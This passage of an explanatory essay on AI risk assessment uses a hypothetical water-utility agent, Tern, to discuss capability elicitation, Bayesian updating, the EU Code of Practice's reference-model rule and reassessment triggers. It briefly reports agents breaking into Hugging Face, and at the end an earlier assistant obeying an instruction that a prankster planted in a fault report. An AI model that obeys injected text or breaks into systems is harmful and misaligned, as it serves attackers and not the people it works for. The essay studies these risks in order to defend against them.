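In He and colleagues' 2026 cup-shuffling experiments, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the four-shuffle problems when it could write out its reasoning. A tester who allowed only a short answer would have recorded a score of no more than 3%.

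Samwald and colleagues require testers to adjust computing time, tools and prompts, to train the model further where useful, and to match the skill of the people who might misuse it. The tests must also match how people are expected to use the model, including with tools that companies have already connected to similar models. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Developers must then leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something.

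A heavily elicited score can mislead in the opposite direction if someone takes it as a forecast of everyday performance, because few customers will give a model expert prompts and hundreds of attempts. Reporting both the ordinary score and the best one, with the conditions for each, solves this problem.

For Tern, the testers build a copy of the company's network and run 20 attempts of eight hours each. If Tern can take over the pumps in 8% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is

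1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%

This is where the 80% in the calculation comes from. If poor prompts and short runs cut Tern's success rate to 1.8%, the same 20 attempts would detect the ability only 30% of the time.

Tern fails all 20 attempts. On the good test, this lowers the estimate from 2.1% to about 0.4%. The same result on the poor test would have lowered it only to 1.5%. Lord and colleagues' question applies here too, because an analyst who would have dismissed a success on the poor test as a fluke should not accept a failure on it as proof of safety.

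### A prediction that could lower trust

Before Tern goes into use, the analyst writes down predictions with dates, as in the scorecard of earlier forecasts. The most useful predictions are those for which the two comparisons lead to different forecasts. For example, the analyst gives Tern a 5% chance of sending a valid command to a pump controller on the test bench by 30 June if it is like last year's assistant, and a 60% chance if it isn't.

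In April Tern sends one. After the clean tests, trust in the comparison had risen slightly, to 91%. By Bayes' rule it now falls to

(0.91 × 0.05) / (0.91 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.6) ≈ 0.46

or 47% without rounding. Given the clean tests, the analyst puts the chance that Tern can take over the pumps at 4.8% if the comparison fails. Multiplying this by the 53% chance that it does fail gives an estimate of about 2.5%, six times what it was after the tests. The true figure should be somewhat higher, since a valid command is itself a step towards controlling the pumps.

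Another test is now well worth €50,000. It should differ from the first, because if poor elicitation hid the ability last time, the same test would probably miss it again. If the analyst hadn't written the prediction down, the technicians might have admired Tern's ingenuity and told nobody.

### When a developer may rely on an earlier assessment

Developers face the same question whenever they release a new version of a model. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*, but the developer must show this separately for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

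To serve as the reference, a model must have gone on sale before the Code appeared, or have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about its architecture, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
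2. The new model scores no higher on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There is no known difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or what the model has access to that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think the risk is higher.

If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to get it evaluated by independent outsiders, make routine six-monthly updates to the model's report, give outside researchers free access to the model, or publish a summary of the report. The developer still has to run its own assessment and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

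This rule is good in most respects. It makes developers assess each risk separately, so a similarity that matters for one risk doesn't excuse a model from scrutiny for another. The third condition is close to Bartha's requirement that no known difference should block the inference. A change of architecture doesn't automatically disqualify a model, which seems right because some changes only make a model cheaper to run.

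But the rule depends on what the developer knows and foresees. Readers of *Perceptrons* knew that multilayer networks had a different architecture but did not foresee what it would allow. The condition's list, which is only of examples, also omits training methods, even though changing them often changes a system's abilities. Quick benchmarks are the tests most likely to understate what a new kind of system can do.

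Models that went on sale before July 2025 can serve as references even if they never had a full assessment under the Code. Small gains could also add up if developers compared each release with the one before, since ten successive gains of 3% make a total gain of 34%. Requiring a fully assessed reference limits this, but the Code doesn't make clear whether a model that used the exemptions can become a reference.

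If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing parts of the assessment. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of the tasks models can complete would triple in that time.

Tern's model would not qualify for cyberattacks, even if it scored the same as last year's on a set of written questions. Longer runs and stored notes give it new ways to cause harm, and the developer knows about both.

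### Who is bound by the Code?

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Developers who don't sign still have to comply with the Act another way.

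The European Commission can now evaluate AI models and restrict access to them, as well as fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

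After recent incidents, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter summarises an open letter that complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The complaint applies strongly to the likeness rule, since developers judge for themselves whether their models qualify.

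The experts who led the work to draft the safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's computing threshold. They recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

### What should force a new assessment?

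Early company policies measured change mainly by *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. The Code uses broader triggers.

| Document | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) | Effective compute more than doubles, or a major breakthrough in methods |
| Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | Effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of progress in fine-tuning |
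| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 | Effective compute grows fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation |
| The EU's Code of Practice (2025) | A material change in abilities, tools, computing in use or the products that contain the model; a serious incident or near miss; signs that the tests are out of date; and, for a developer's most capable models, usually six months |

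Effective compute would have missed the most important differences between Tern and last year's assistant, because longer runs and stored notes require no extra training. The Code covers both, but it lets developers decide what counts as "material", which leaves more room for dispute than a number does.

Under the Code, a model's similarity to another can also add to its developer's duties. An incident involving a similar model is a reason for a developer to reassess its own, even if its own has not caused an incident. A developer of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face should therefore have reviewed its own assessment. When a developer changes a model that is already on sale, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

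All three companies have revised their policies since the versions in the table. Anthropic's first policy tied required safeguards to levels of ability and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has rules on the timing, contents and external review of regular Risk Reports. In April Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, to request such reviews.

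OpenAI still uses thresholds of ability and applied one to its Astra model. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for stronger safeguards. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework.

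Acting on a preliminary finding was sensible, because safeguards take time to build. But an ability threshold prompts action only if someone runs the right test, so a policy also needs triggers that people can observe without testing, such as a new tool or a fixed date. The water company's triggers for Tern include any new model version, tool or login; longer runs; a different type of controller; an incident with a similar agent; a failed prediction; and the passing of six months.

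### When every release counts as new

Treating every system as unprecedented is expensive, though an assessor who has seen comparisons fail may decide to do so. If the water company had assumed a 20% risk for each of ten routine updates to last year's assistant, it would have spent €3 million isolating controls at ten sites. The expected damage was only €100,000 at the 0.1% risk that the comparison supported.

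Repeating the full assessment after every update would also take a lot of testers' time. If a developer updated a model every month and a test team spent 20 working days on each of the four main risks named in the Code, the work would take 960 days a year, or nearly four teams working full time. The Code lets developers avoid this by keeping the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

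Looking at old cases also brings up information that people would otherwise overlook. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a school course with a small team. Everyone on the team, including a man with considerable experience of such projects, predicted that a proposal would be ready in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the man how similar projects had gone. He recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man had known about the earlier teams when he made his first prediction, but he had treated the project as a new one.

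Old cases can help even when they differ greatly from the new one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics object that AI is software with countless uses, whereas a nuclear weapon is a single kind of device. Hatz answers that many of the lessons don't depend on close similarity. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got through the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and argues that an AI developer therefore can't count on a long lead over its rivals in which to do safety work. This lesson carries over because people can leak ideas in either field. Hatz adds that it is also useful to find out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

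The water company's assistant from last year once followed an instruction that a prankster had typed into a fault report, because it read reports and orders as a single stream of text. Tern reads them the same way. Although the older assistant was a doubtful guide to whether Tern could learn the controllers' language, it is good evidence that Tern shares this weakness, so the company should keep screening fault reports before Tern sees them.
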